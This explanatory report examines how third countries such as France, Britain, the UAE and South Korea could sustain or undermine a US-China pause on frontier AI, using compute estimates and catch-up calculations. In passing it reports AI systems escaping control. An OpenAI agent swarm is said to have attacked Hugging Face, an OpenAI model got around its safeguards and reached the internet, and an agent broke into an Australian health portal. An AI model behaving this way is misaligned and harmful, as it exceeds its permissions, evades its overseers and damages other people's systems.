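# How countries other than the US and China would affect a pause in AI development

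## What is an AI pause, and where do other countries come in?

An AI pause is an agreed halt, or a cap, on training AI systems beyond a stated level of capability or computing power. The systems it would touch are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A small number of companies train these models, and the leading ones are American or Chinese, so most discussion of a pause starts from a deal between Washington and Beijing. Such a deal would leave every other state outside it, at least at first. Several of these third countries have AI laboratories of their own or large stocks of chips, and a few are home to firms without which nobody can make an advanced AI chip at all. A pause between the two leaders might therefore hold or fail because of decisions in London, The Hague, Seoul or Abu Dhabi. (The European Union counts as a single third country where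 it acts as one.)

No pause was in force on 4 December 2026, and neither the US nor China had announced talks on one. Any account of how a pause would be enforced is partly conjecture, because governments have not yet enforced a halt on AI training, and nobody has seen what countries outside one do in its second year. The locations of chip factories and the terms of export laws are public.

### Pauses, pacing and bans

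The proposal reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the best model of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. The laboratories carried on, but the proposal is still a useful template because it had a threshold and a duration, and it applied to every laboratory. The institute also asked for a pause that outsiders could verify. Verification means checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement, for example by inspecting data centres or using records of where chips went.

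A permanent ban differs from a pause mainly in having no planned end. The distinction can blur, since a pause that ends only when scientists agree that it is safe to go on could last for decades. Some politicians want both. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, asks for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference matters a good deal for third countries, because a state that stays out of a one-year pause gains at most a year on the leaders, while one that stays out of a ban can keep gaining for as long as the ban lasts.

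Pacing, a weaker idea, means slowing the rate at which models improve without stopping development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, set out a plan for it in September 2026 and linked the phrase to a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He had changed his mind about speed because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over the summer. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers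 of strong models from the weak ones of that time. He believes an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants the law to slow development instead, by making companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days.

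OpenAI's answer, on the same day, is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Such a cap would stop nothing until governments agreed on it and the best models reached it, at which point it would be a pause by the definition above. Altman also thinks it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

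Companies have also paused work on their own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. These halts were partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company that pauses on its own can also resume on its own, and its decision doesn't bind competitors at home or abroad.

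### What frontier training needs, and why enforcement plans start with chips

A model learns through an enormous amount of repeated arithmetic on text and other data. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the usual measure of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Compute is the computing power behind the run, and the total follows from a simple product:

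total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × running time in seconds

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in a number format that developers often use for training. If a company runs 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of the peak, the total is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or roughly 3.5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP). With 10,000 chips, the same total takes 1,000 days. A country with a tenth of the chips can therefore reach the same total, but more slowly. Normally it would fall further behind in that time because the leaders keep advancing, but during a pause they would not be advancing.

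Besides chips, a developer needs a data centre, electricity and funding. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, with its servers and cooling, needs well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. The developer also needs researchers who know how to run training at that scale, as well as data and methods, many of which are trade secrets.

Most proposals for enforcing a pause still rely on controlling AI chips, including a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The other inputs are hard to control. Researchers publish their methods and move between employers and countries, and a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. Chips are physical objects that only a few firms can make, and training a frontier model takes many of them. Officials can count chips, refuse to license their export and look for the buildings that house large numbers of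 them.

Limiting AI development by controlling chips and computing power has weaknesses. Better methods let developers train a more capable model with the same chips, so a cap set in FLOP becomes less strict every year unless governments lower it. Refusing to sell a country new chips doesn't affect the ones it already has. Developers can also rent chips over the internet, including chips in other countries.

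Washington and Beijing are already in dispute over that last gap. Chinese organisations have rented computing capacity abroad instead of buying hardware that US rules deny them, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports new US Commerce Department restrictions on access through overseas data centres. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that in his first essay Amodei asked for a crackdown on this practice and on chip smuggling, and for an end to sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls are meant to keep China behind. A pause that China joined would have a different purpose but would need much the same controls, and many of these already have to operate in countries other than the US and China.

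### Four roles for a third country

First, a third country may have AI developers of its own. In France, for example, the Paris company Mistral AI trains its own general-purpose models. If the US and China agreed on a cap, the French government (or the EU) would have to decide whether Mistral must respect it. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, President Trump told reporters on 20 November that the US leads and China comes second, and suggested that no other country is close. If he is right, a developer outside those two countries could not break a pause in its first months. How long that would remain true depends on which chips outside developers can get and how much of their technology the paused leaders have already given away.

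A host is a country with data centres on its territory, whoever owns the machines inside. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 and American partners, including OpenAI, are building one of the largest AI campuses outside the US. The United Arab Emirates controls the land, the electricity supply and access to the building, so inspectors would need its consent. Trump may shrink the role of hosts. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. Such a rule would stop new American sites abroad, but it would not by itself bring back chips that are already overseas.

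The Netherlands is a supplier of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns, and it needs export licences from the Dutch government. By refusing a licence, the government can keep a country from building a leading chip factory. A refusal takes years to have an effect, though, because existing factories keep running and existing chips stay in use.

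The fourth role is inspector or convenor. Britain has tried both. Its government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, including American ones before their release, and in 2023 it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the US and China signed the same declaration. During a pause, neither the US nor China would readily let the other's officials into its data centres, but they might be more willing to admit inspectors from a third party. China might not accept a close American ally as the inspector, and might prefer Singapore or the United Nations.

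Countries can hold several of these roles at once, and the roles can conflict. A government might help keep chipmaking machines from other states while its own laboratory trains models beyond the cap.

### Where Washington and Beijing stood in early December 2026

The US and China agreed to talk about AI, but to little else. On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Beijing confirmed it the next day as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both announcements. Under them, the two governments will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and will have a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The quoted passages don't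 include any limits on training AI.

Even the incident channel would first require both governments to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on, as Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. The channel also includes only the US and China, although incidents can affect other countries. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government health data portals.

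It is unclear what became of the November round. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, and Bessent reported afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting contains that agreement. Neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that the dialogue's status is uncertain and that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up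 meeting at the summit. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and a day later in Washington he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details. He told another reporter that both leaders want moderate safety rules. He probably rejects international controls but is open to a small agreement between "the two of us", as he put it. A pause would be a bigger step, and it would need other countries to work. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* that Bessent says the US must stay ahead, and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, says a moratorium would hand the advantage to China.

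Amodei's plan is more ambitious and gives some third countries a definite role. It has three steps, which need not follow strictly in order. First, companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that others can check the companies' promises. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. Britain, France, Japan or South Korea would thus join before China. The November essay describes the last step more narrowly, as the US coordinating with China while keeping its export controls, and leaves open what the allies would do at that stage.

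Chinese commentators have taken the order of the steps as evidence of the motive behind them. The state-backed Global Times called the first essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The state-run China Daily compared the proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. A third country could say the same of a pause that Washington and Beijing drew up by themselves. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a government-linked institute on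 AI strategy, wants the pace to depend on evidence and the market, and wants incident reporting to be mandatory.

These sources are newspapers and advisers, and what Beijing would accept in a negotiation may be different. In Shenzhen, Xi himself asked for safety coordination with the US, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kanchwala reports that Xi has also urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI, which would give third countries a say in the kind of global arrangement that Trump rejects.

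## Which other countries could continue frontier AI development?

If the US and China paused tomorrow, probably no third country could train a model as good as the best American ones within a few months. Several other countries have or will soon have large numbers of AI chips on their territory, and some have capable developers, but few have both. The planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi is mostly for American companies. France's Mistral is a serious developer, but it has so far trained its models on fairly few chips.

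### Where the usual shares come from

Articles on AI policy often give the US about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, repeats these numbers in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* without giving a source. They match the results of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), a study of about 500 large systems. As of March 2025, it found AI chips with the combined computing power of 850,000 Nvidia H100s in the US, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a US Federal Reserve note, gives 74%, 14% and 4.8%, but it uses a later version of the same data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

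The count includes only systems that stand on one campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when they first ran. Pilz and colleagues worked from public announcements and estimate that they captured only 10–20% of the capacity that meets this definition, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. They also think they covered government machines much better than company ones. If government machines make up a larger share of capacity in Europe and Japan than in the US, which seems likely, the count makes those places look somewhat stronger than they are. Adding a single large system can also shift the whole distribution. Even so, they consider the split between countries broadly right, because they checked it against other data.

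China's 15% share also depends on the unit. It is a share of operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers use for training. By that measure, China's total is 21% of the American total. In H100-equivalents, which the study calculates using the shortest number format each chip supports, it is 13% of the American total, presumably because many of the chips in China can't do the faster 8-bit arithmetic.

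Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, provides newer figures based on customs records in *Geopolitics of AI*. In October 2026 it estimated that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, compared with roughly 10% in the older count. The increase doesn't prove that these countries have gained ground, because the two methods are too different. For example, customs records can include small sites that were never announced.

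Smuggling makes the customs figures less certain. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the chips recorded as going to third countries may therefore be in China.

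The newer estimates for Europe are no higher than the old one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, assumes a share of roughly 5% of the world total. The known AI data centres in its database reach about 2 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2026. The forecast puts world capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year, so 2 GW would be only about 3% of the total by December. The 5% may therefore be too high, unless the database misses many sites, which its compilers say is possible.

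These percentages are small, but the total stock is very large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the AI chips sold in recent years at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Five per cent of 15 million is 750,000, and 18% is 2.7 million. The training run worked out earlier needed 100,000, so countries outside the US and China already have enough chips for a very large training run. However, those chips are spread over many buildings, and their owners mostly use them for something else. The leaders are also adding chips far faster than any third country. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

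### Chips in a country and chips under its control

A country's share of AI chips usually refers to the chips located there. A foreign company may own them, and a different company may use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. They have data centres in many countries, so they own part of the computing power in Britain and Germany. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University count in which American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The count does not account for the size of each hub.

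Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user of a 1 GW part of the Abu Dhabi campus. If the US told OpenAI to stop training, OpenAI would presumably stop in Abu Dhabi too, and the Emirates could continue only with whatever share G42, the campus's Emirati builder, controls. Whether the host government could lawfully take over the rest depends on its powers over foreign-owned data centres. To use the machines, it would also need people who can run them, as well as software updates and spare parts from American suppliers.

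Google DeepMind, one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world, has its headquarters in London and employs many British researchers. But Google owns it, and it trains its models on Google's chips. A pause that bound Google would also bind DeepMind, so Britain could not count on the laboratory to continue frontier development. Britain might still gain from the pause if some of those researchers left for a company that was still allowed to train large models.

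Control also depends on the future supply of chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that the US could block chip deliveries to a foreign project that threatened its lead. Governments in France, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have begun to invest in AI infrastructure at home, but almost all the chips they plan to install are American designs, so even a government that owns its data centre depends on the US for the next generation of chips.

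### What each country has

State-owned supercomputers are the easiest part of a country's stock of AI chips to identify, but they are small compared with the leading companies' systems. Of three that opened in 2025, Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, Japan's ABCI 3.0 about 6,000 and Britain's Isambard-AI about 5,400. The American company xAI had 200,000 chips in its Colossus system in Tennessee by March 2025, and the successor to Colossus is now the largest AI data centre in the world.

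Planned capacity is much larger than existing capacity. The table's capacity figures come from Europe 2031. The chip estimates, in H100-equivalents, come from Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites. The last column names a developer based in the country and one of its models, with a date. That model may not be the developer's newest.

| Country | Announced or forecast capacity | Planned site with a chip estimate | Home developer and one of its models |
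|---|---|---|---|
| UK | One site above 0.5 GW by 2031 | – | Stability AI: Stable Diffusion 3.5, for images (October 2024) |
| France | About 8 GW by 2031 | Fluidstack campus, 1 GW: 1.3 million (2028) | Mistral AI: Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) |
| Germany | About 2 GW by 2031 | – | Black Forest Labs: FLUX.2, for images (November 2025) |
| Japan | Sites of several hundred megawatts | – | NTT: tsuzumi 2 (October 2025) |
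| South Korea | 4 GW in two projects | South-western site, 3 GW: 5.1 million (2028) | LG AI Research: K-EXAONE (January 2026) |
| UAE | 5 GW | Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW: 20 million (2030) | Technology Innovation Institute: Falcon-H1 (May 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW in three projects | DataVolt at Neom, 1.5 GW: 5.1 million (2031) | Humain: ALLaM 34B (August 2025) |
| India | 5 GW in three projects | Reliance at Jamnagar, 1 GW: 1.1 million (2027) | Sarvam AI: Sarvam-105B (February 2026) |
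| Canada | 3.6 GW in two projects | – | Cohere: Command A (March 2025) |

The chip estimates are very rough. Epoch AI based most of them on the announced power supply and expected year of completion, assuming that later chips will do more with the same electricity. That is why it gives the same estimate, 5.1 million H100-equivalents, for a 3 GW site in South Korea and a 1.5 GW site in Saudi Arabia. If the Saudi site opened with older chips, it would have perhaps half as many. Developers sometimes cancel projects or build only the first phase. The first phase at Neom is 300 MW, and Humain's first order in Saudi Arabia was for 18,000 Nvidia chips, out of several hundred thousand that it plans to install over five years. Trump's opposition to American data centres abroad also makes the plans less certain, especially in Abu Dhabi.

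Some rankings count such plans as if the machines were already running. Voronoi (2025) ranks the Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s, and no chip comes close to that. The total is also well above Epoch AI's figure of 15 million for the whole world. Epoch AI's list of plans includes about 22.5 million H100-equivalents for the Abu Dhabi campus and its OpenAI section combined, so the ranking almost certainly includes them.

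France is probably the best placed of the nine. Epoch AI lists Mistral as a user of the gigawatt campus planned there for 2028, which would have nearly 500,000 new Nvidia chips. Europe 2031 projects that France will have 37% of Europe's AI computing power by 2031. However, part of the money for the campus is Emirati, and the chips are American.

Britain has the researchers, but no British-owned company develops large general-purpose models near the frontier (Google DeepMind belongs to the US company Alphabet). Britain added 0.2 GW of data centre capacity in 2024, compared with 5.8 GW in the US, according to Haag. Germany has a large public supercomputer, but its best-known AI start-up makes image generators, which wouldn't help much with the kind of development a pause is meant to stop.

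Japan and South Korea have rich technology companies that train their own language models, mostly for domestic customers. South Korea has the larger data centre plans, including a 3 GW site that its backers expect to cost as much as $35 billion. According to Haag, private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 came to only about $6 billion in Japan, compared with $15 billion in Canada, $28 billion in Britain, roughly $50 billion in the EU and over $470 billion in the US. These figures omit much of what large companies and governments spend, but the gap with the US is too wide for that to explain.

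The Gulf states could have the most chips if their plans work out, and they have the money to hire foreign researchers, but their own models are much further behind. India's largest planned site in Epoch AI's list belongs to an Indian company, Reliance, so it is more plausibly a national capability than the Abu Dhabi site. But Reliance plans to use it mostly for its telecoms business and for cloud customers. Canada has two large planned sites and Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses.

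### How far behind are the developers?

Other countries release far fewer leading models than the US and China. In 2024 the US and China together released 73 cutting-edge models and the rest of the world released 13, according to *Capability club*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Keynes writes in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* that just one of the 64 top large language models in late 2026 was European. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated computing power used to train each year's notable models and shows that the US and China now account for nearly all of it. This measure is better than a count of models, since a country can release many small ones, but it relies on estimates and leaves out any model whose training compute nobody has been able to estimate.

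The number of chips a developer trains on roughly indicates how far it is from the frontier. Mistral said it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. That is 3% of the cluster in the earlier example and 1.5% of Colossus nine months before the model's release. The planned French campus would be about 13 times the size of the example cluster. If Mistral could use a large part of the campus, chips would no longer be its main constraint.

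Another way to measure the distance is a benchmark index, such as the one from the company Artificial Analysis, which combines a model's results on several tests into one score. The score is more useful for choosing a model than for judging whether its developer could continue alone during a pause. A model can score well because its developer started from someone else's work. For example, K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025, builds on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped releasing such models, the university would have to do the expensive first stage of training itself. An index also excludes models that testers can't use, such as any that OpenAI or Anthropic has built and kept private. And the score of today's model doesn't measure how many chips its developer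 will have for the next one.

### Would a joint programme create another frontier developer?

Since no other country can match the US or China alone, several people have proposed that other countries combine their money and chips. ECFR proposes a "club" of the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Its members would run joint research programmes and look for cheaper routes to frontier models, on the theory that current methods may soon reach their limits. France and Germany made a start in November 2025 with a Frontier AI Initiative, which is backed by 30 leading researchers and meant to attract public and private money. ECFR also proposes opening the EU's planned AI gigafactories to the other members, who would pay a contribution and share their own computing facilities in return. The EU has budgeted €20 billion for the gigafactories, each of which would have up to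 100,000 advanced chips.

President Emmanuel Macron of France made a similar appeal around the United Nations meetings in September 2026. According to GZERO Media, he invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment. Gulf money and French engineers would complement each other better than most of the pairings ECFR lists.

Such a group of rich countries could afford the hardware for one leading AI supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus cost $7 billion in early 2025, and they extend the trend to about $14 billion for the leading system in mid-2026 and $25 billion in mid-2027. Matching the American companies would cost far more, because they have many such systems and replace them constantly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest of these companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026,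 or about 2% of US GDP. Much of that computing serves customers, so a group that only wanted to train one good model could spend far less.

The published estimates for Europe are nevertheless very high. Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years for building a frontier model, and treats the idea as unrealistic. The Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, estimates that making Europe self-sufficient in cloud computing and AI, a different and broader goal, would cost close to $600 billion over a decade. Spread evenly, that is about $60 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the American companies are spending in 2026.

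Other obstacles may be harder to overcome than funding. The club would have to buy its chips from an American company, and the US government would have to allow the sale. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have half as many as Colossus had in March 2025, although newer chips would make up some of the difference. Governments would have to agree on where to build, who runs the laboratory and who may use the finished model, and several would want the jobs in their own countries. The programme would also have to hire researchers away from companies that pay extremely well. Without a pause, these delays would probably keep the club from reaching the frontier, because the frontier would have moved on by the time the first model was ready.

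A pause would remove that last problem and might leave some of the world's best researchers looking for work. A joint programme that looks hopeless today could then become another frontier developer if it could still get chips, though it might need years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes a more modest claim about cooperation under present conditions. It argues that middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight that cannot individually match the US or China, can together preserve "meaningful technological agency".

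A joint programme could help or hinder a pause, depending on its purpose. ECFR wants the club to begin with development and leave regulation for later, because most of the possible members put innovation first and are not interested in joint rules. Such a club would have a reason to continue development while others stopped. Miailhe also wants countries to pool resources, but for shared security programmes that would test models and give members a role in verification, which would make a pause easier to enforce. The two plans would need many of the same people and machines, so a programme that started as one could turn into the other after a change of government or a security scare.

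### Compute without the frontier race

Some European politicians don't want to join the race to build frontier AI. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, argues in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that Europe should treat computing capacity as a matter of security of supply, just as Finland stores grain, fuel and medicine. She wants Europe to have enough trusted capacity to run essential systems and test models when markets fail or a supplier cuts it off. She says this "has nothing to do with the race for frontier AI", for which Europe has neither the appetite nor the investment. She gives the example of Meta, which still struggles to catch up even though she expects it to spend around $125 billion on chips this year, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence last year.

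She is right about the investment so far, and a country can run hospitals and tax offices with models well below the frontier. If most European governments agree with her, they would lose little by joining a pause. They might welcome one, since their suppliers would stop increasing their lead.

Companies use many of the same chips to run models and to train them. *Europe 2031* forecasts that Europe will have 21 GW of computing capacity in 2031, and it could then use part of this for training if its politics changed. Training on chips spread over several countries would be less convenient than training on one large campus, but this is a limited obstacle. According to Pilz and colleagues, Google and OpenAI have reportedly already trained models across several sites.

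## How quickly could an outside country catch up with paused leaders?

At published rates of progress, an outside country with about 10,000 good AI chips would need roughly one to four years to catch up with the best model the paused leaders had trained. The range is wide because researchers can measure only roughly how fast training methods improve, and don't know whether the methods would keep improving after the leading laboratories stopped. Surpassing that model would take longer.

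### What would move an outside programme forward

A country outside the pause would keep the chips it already has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that would deny such countries new chips, and it expects their stocks to shrink as chips break and become obsolete. Without such limits, their stocks would probably grow. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country that could still buy its usual share would soon have far more computing power than it started with. Its share might rise if the paused companies cut their orders.

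Better algorithms and cleaner data have much the same effect as extra chips. If a pause only capped the size of training runs, researchers at the paused companies could still improve their methods on small runs, and outsiders could use whatever they published. For this reason, the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would restrict some research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

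An outside developer could also train its own model on answers collected from the leaders' finished models, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed to build a model that is good at a broad range of tasks several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) can be enough to distil R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller models learn less this way. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. During a pause on training, distillation would remain possible for as long as the companies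 kept selling access to their models, and nobody could recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

Researchers could relocate too. MIRI worries that even a few who moved to an outside state would give its programme a disproportionate boost, and that paused countries might secretly move research to laboratories there. Some researchers have already left OpenAI for Mistral, but the leaders currently attract people with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Rules against assisting outside programmes could slow relocation, but some knowledge would spread anyway. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published little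 about it. However, researchers who relocated couldn't bring chips with them, and would need them to run experiments, which use most of a laboratory's computing power.

AI systems can also help with the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to become much larger within a few years. These gains normally favour the leaders, who can run more copies of better models. During a pause, an outside laboratory could use the same frozen models as everyone else if it could still rent them, though it would need its own chips to test the resulting ideas.

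### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the leaders stopped at a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. This was the largest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model as of September 2025, though it labels the figure speculative. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would finish the run in about 145 days, and 10,000 would take 3.96 years.

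An outside developer would be unwise to start such a run on the first day of the pause, because its methods would be badly out of date by the end. Let T be the length of the run in years with today's methods, and let a be the factor by which better methods cut the required computing power each year. A developer that waits t years and then trains will finish after

t + T / a^t years.

Waiting another month adds a month to the first term but reduces the second. The total is smallest when a^t = T ln a, where ln is the natural logarithm. The training itself then takes 1 / ln a years, and the whole plan takes

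(1 + ln(T ln a)) / ln a years.

This applies when T ln a is greater than 1; otherwise, the developer should start at once. The table shows results for 10,000 H100s and for 3,000 H100s, about the computing power Mistral used for Mistral Large 3.

| Yearly reduction in computing power needed (a) | Catch-up time with 10,000 H100s | Catch-up time with 3,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 13.2 years |
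| 1.5-fold | 3.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 16-fold | 1.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |

If the leaders' last run had been ten times as large, catching up would take another ln 10 / ln a years, which is 2.1 years at a = 3 and 1.3 at a = 6. New chips can matter as much as new methods. A country that doubled its stock of chips every year while it waited would catch up as quickly at a = 3 as a country with a fixed stock at a = 6. Distillation could matter even more. A one-off fivefold reduction in the compute needed would shorten the run on 10,000 chips from four years to less than ten months, and at a = 3 the country would have no reason to wait before starting it.

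This simplified example assumes that the outside developer is as efficient as the leaders from the first day, which is generous, and that it can use all its chips for one run. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the American leaders, spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs. An outside developer could run experiments while it waited, but it would probably also need to run some during training.

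The computing power that the leaders used to train a model is also a poor guide to how hard that model would be to match. Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released about six months later, scores 148.2. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the two models may not be exactly equal. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than an eightieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could do that much computation in 17 days. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, which explains part of the gap. Moonshot also had half a year of other companies' progress to draw on, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude.

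This suggests that an outsider could catch up much faster than the table implies. But the leaders have since moved well beyond Grok 4. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's table gives no estimate of the computing power used to train it. If the best models of December 2026 took far more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an outsider would need longer to catch up than the table implies.

### How fast do training methods improve?

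The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of training data. The researchers allowed for each parameter and each word of training data becoming more useful every year, then worked out how much less of both a developer needs to reach the same error rate. Their data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

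The sixfold estimate is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score, C, and related it to the computing power used in training, F:

C = k ln F + b

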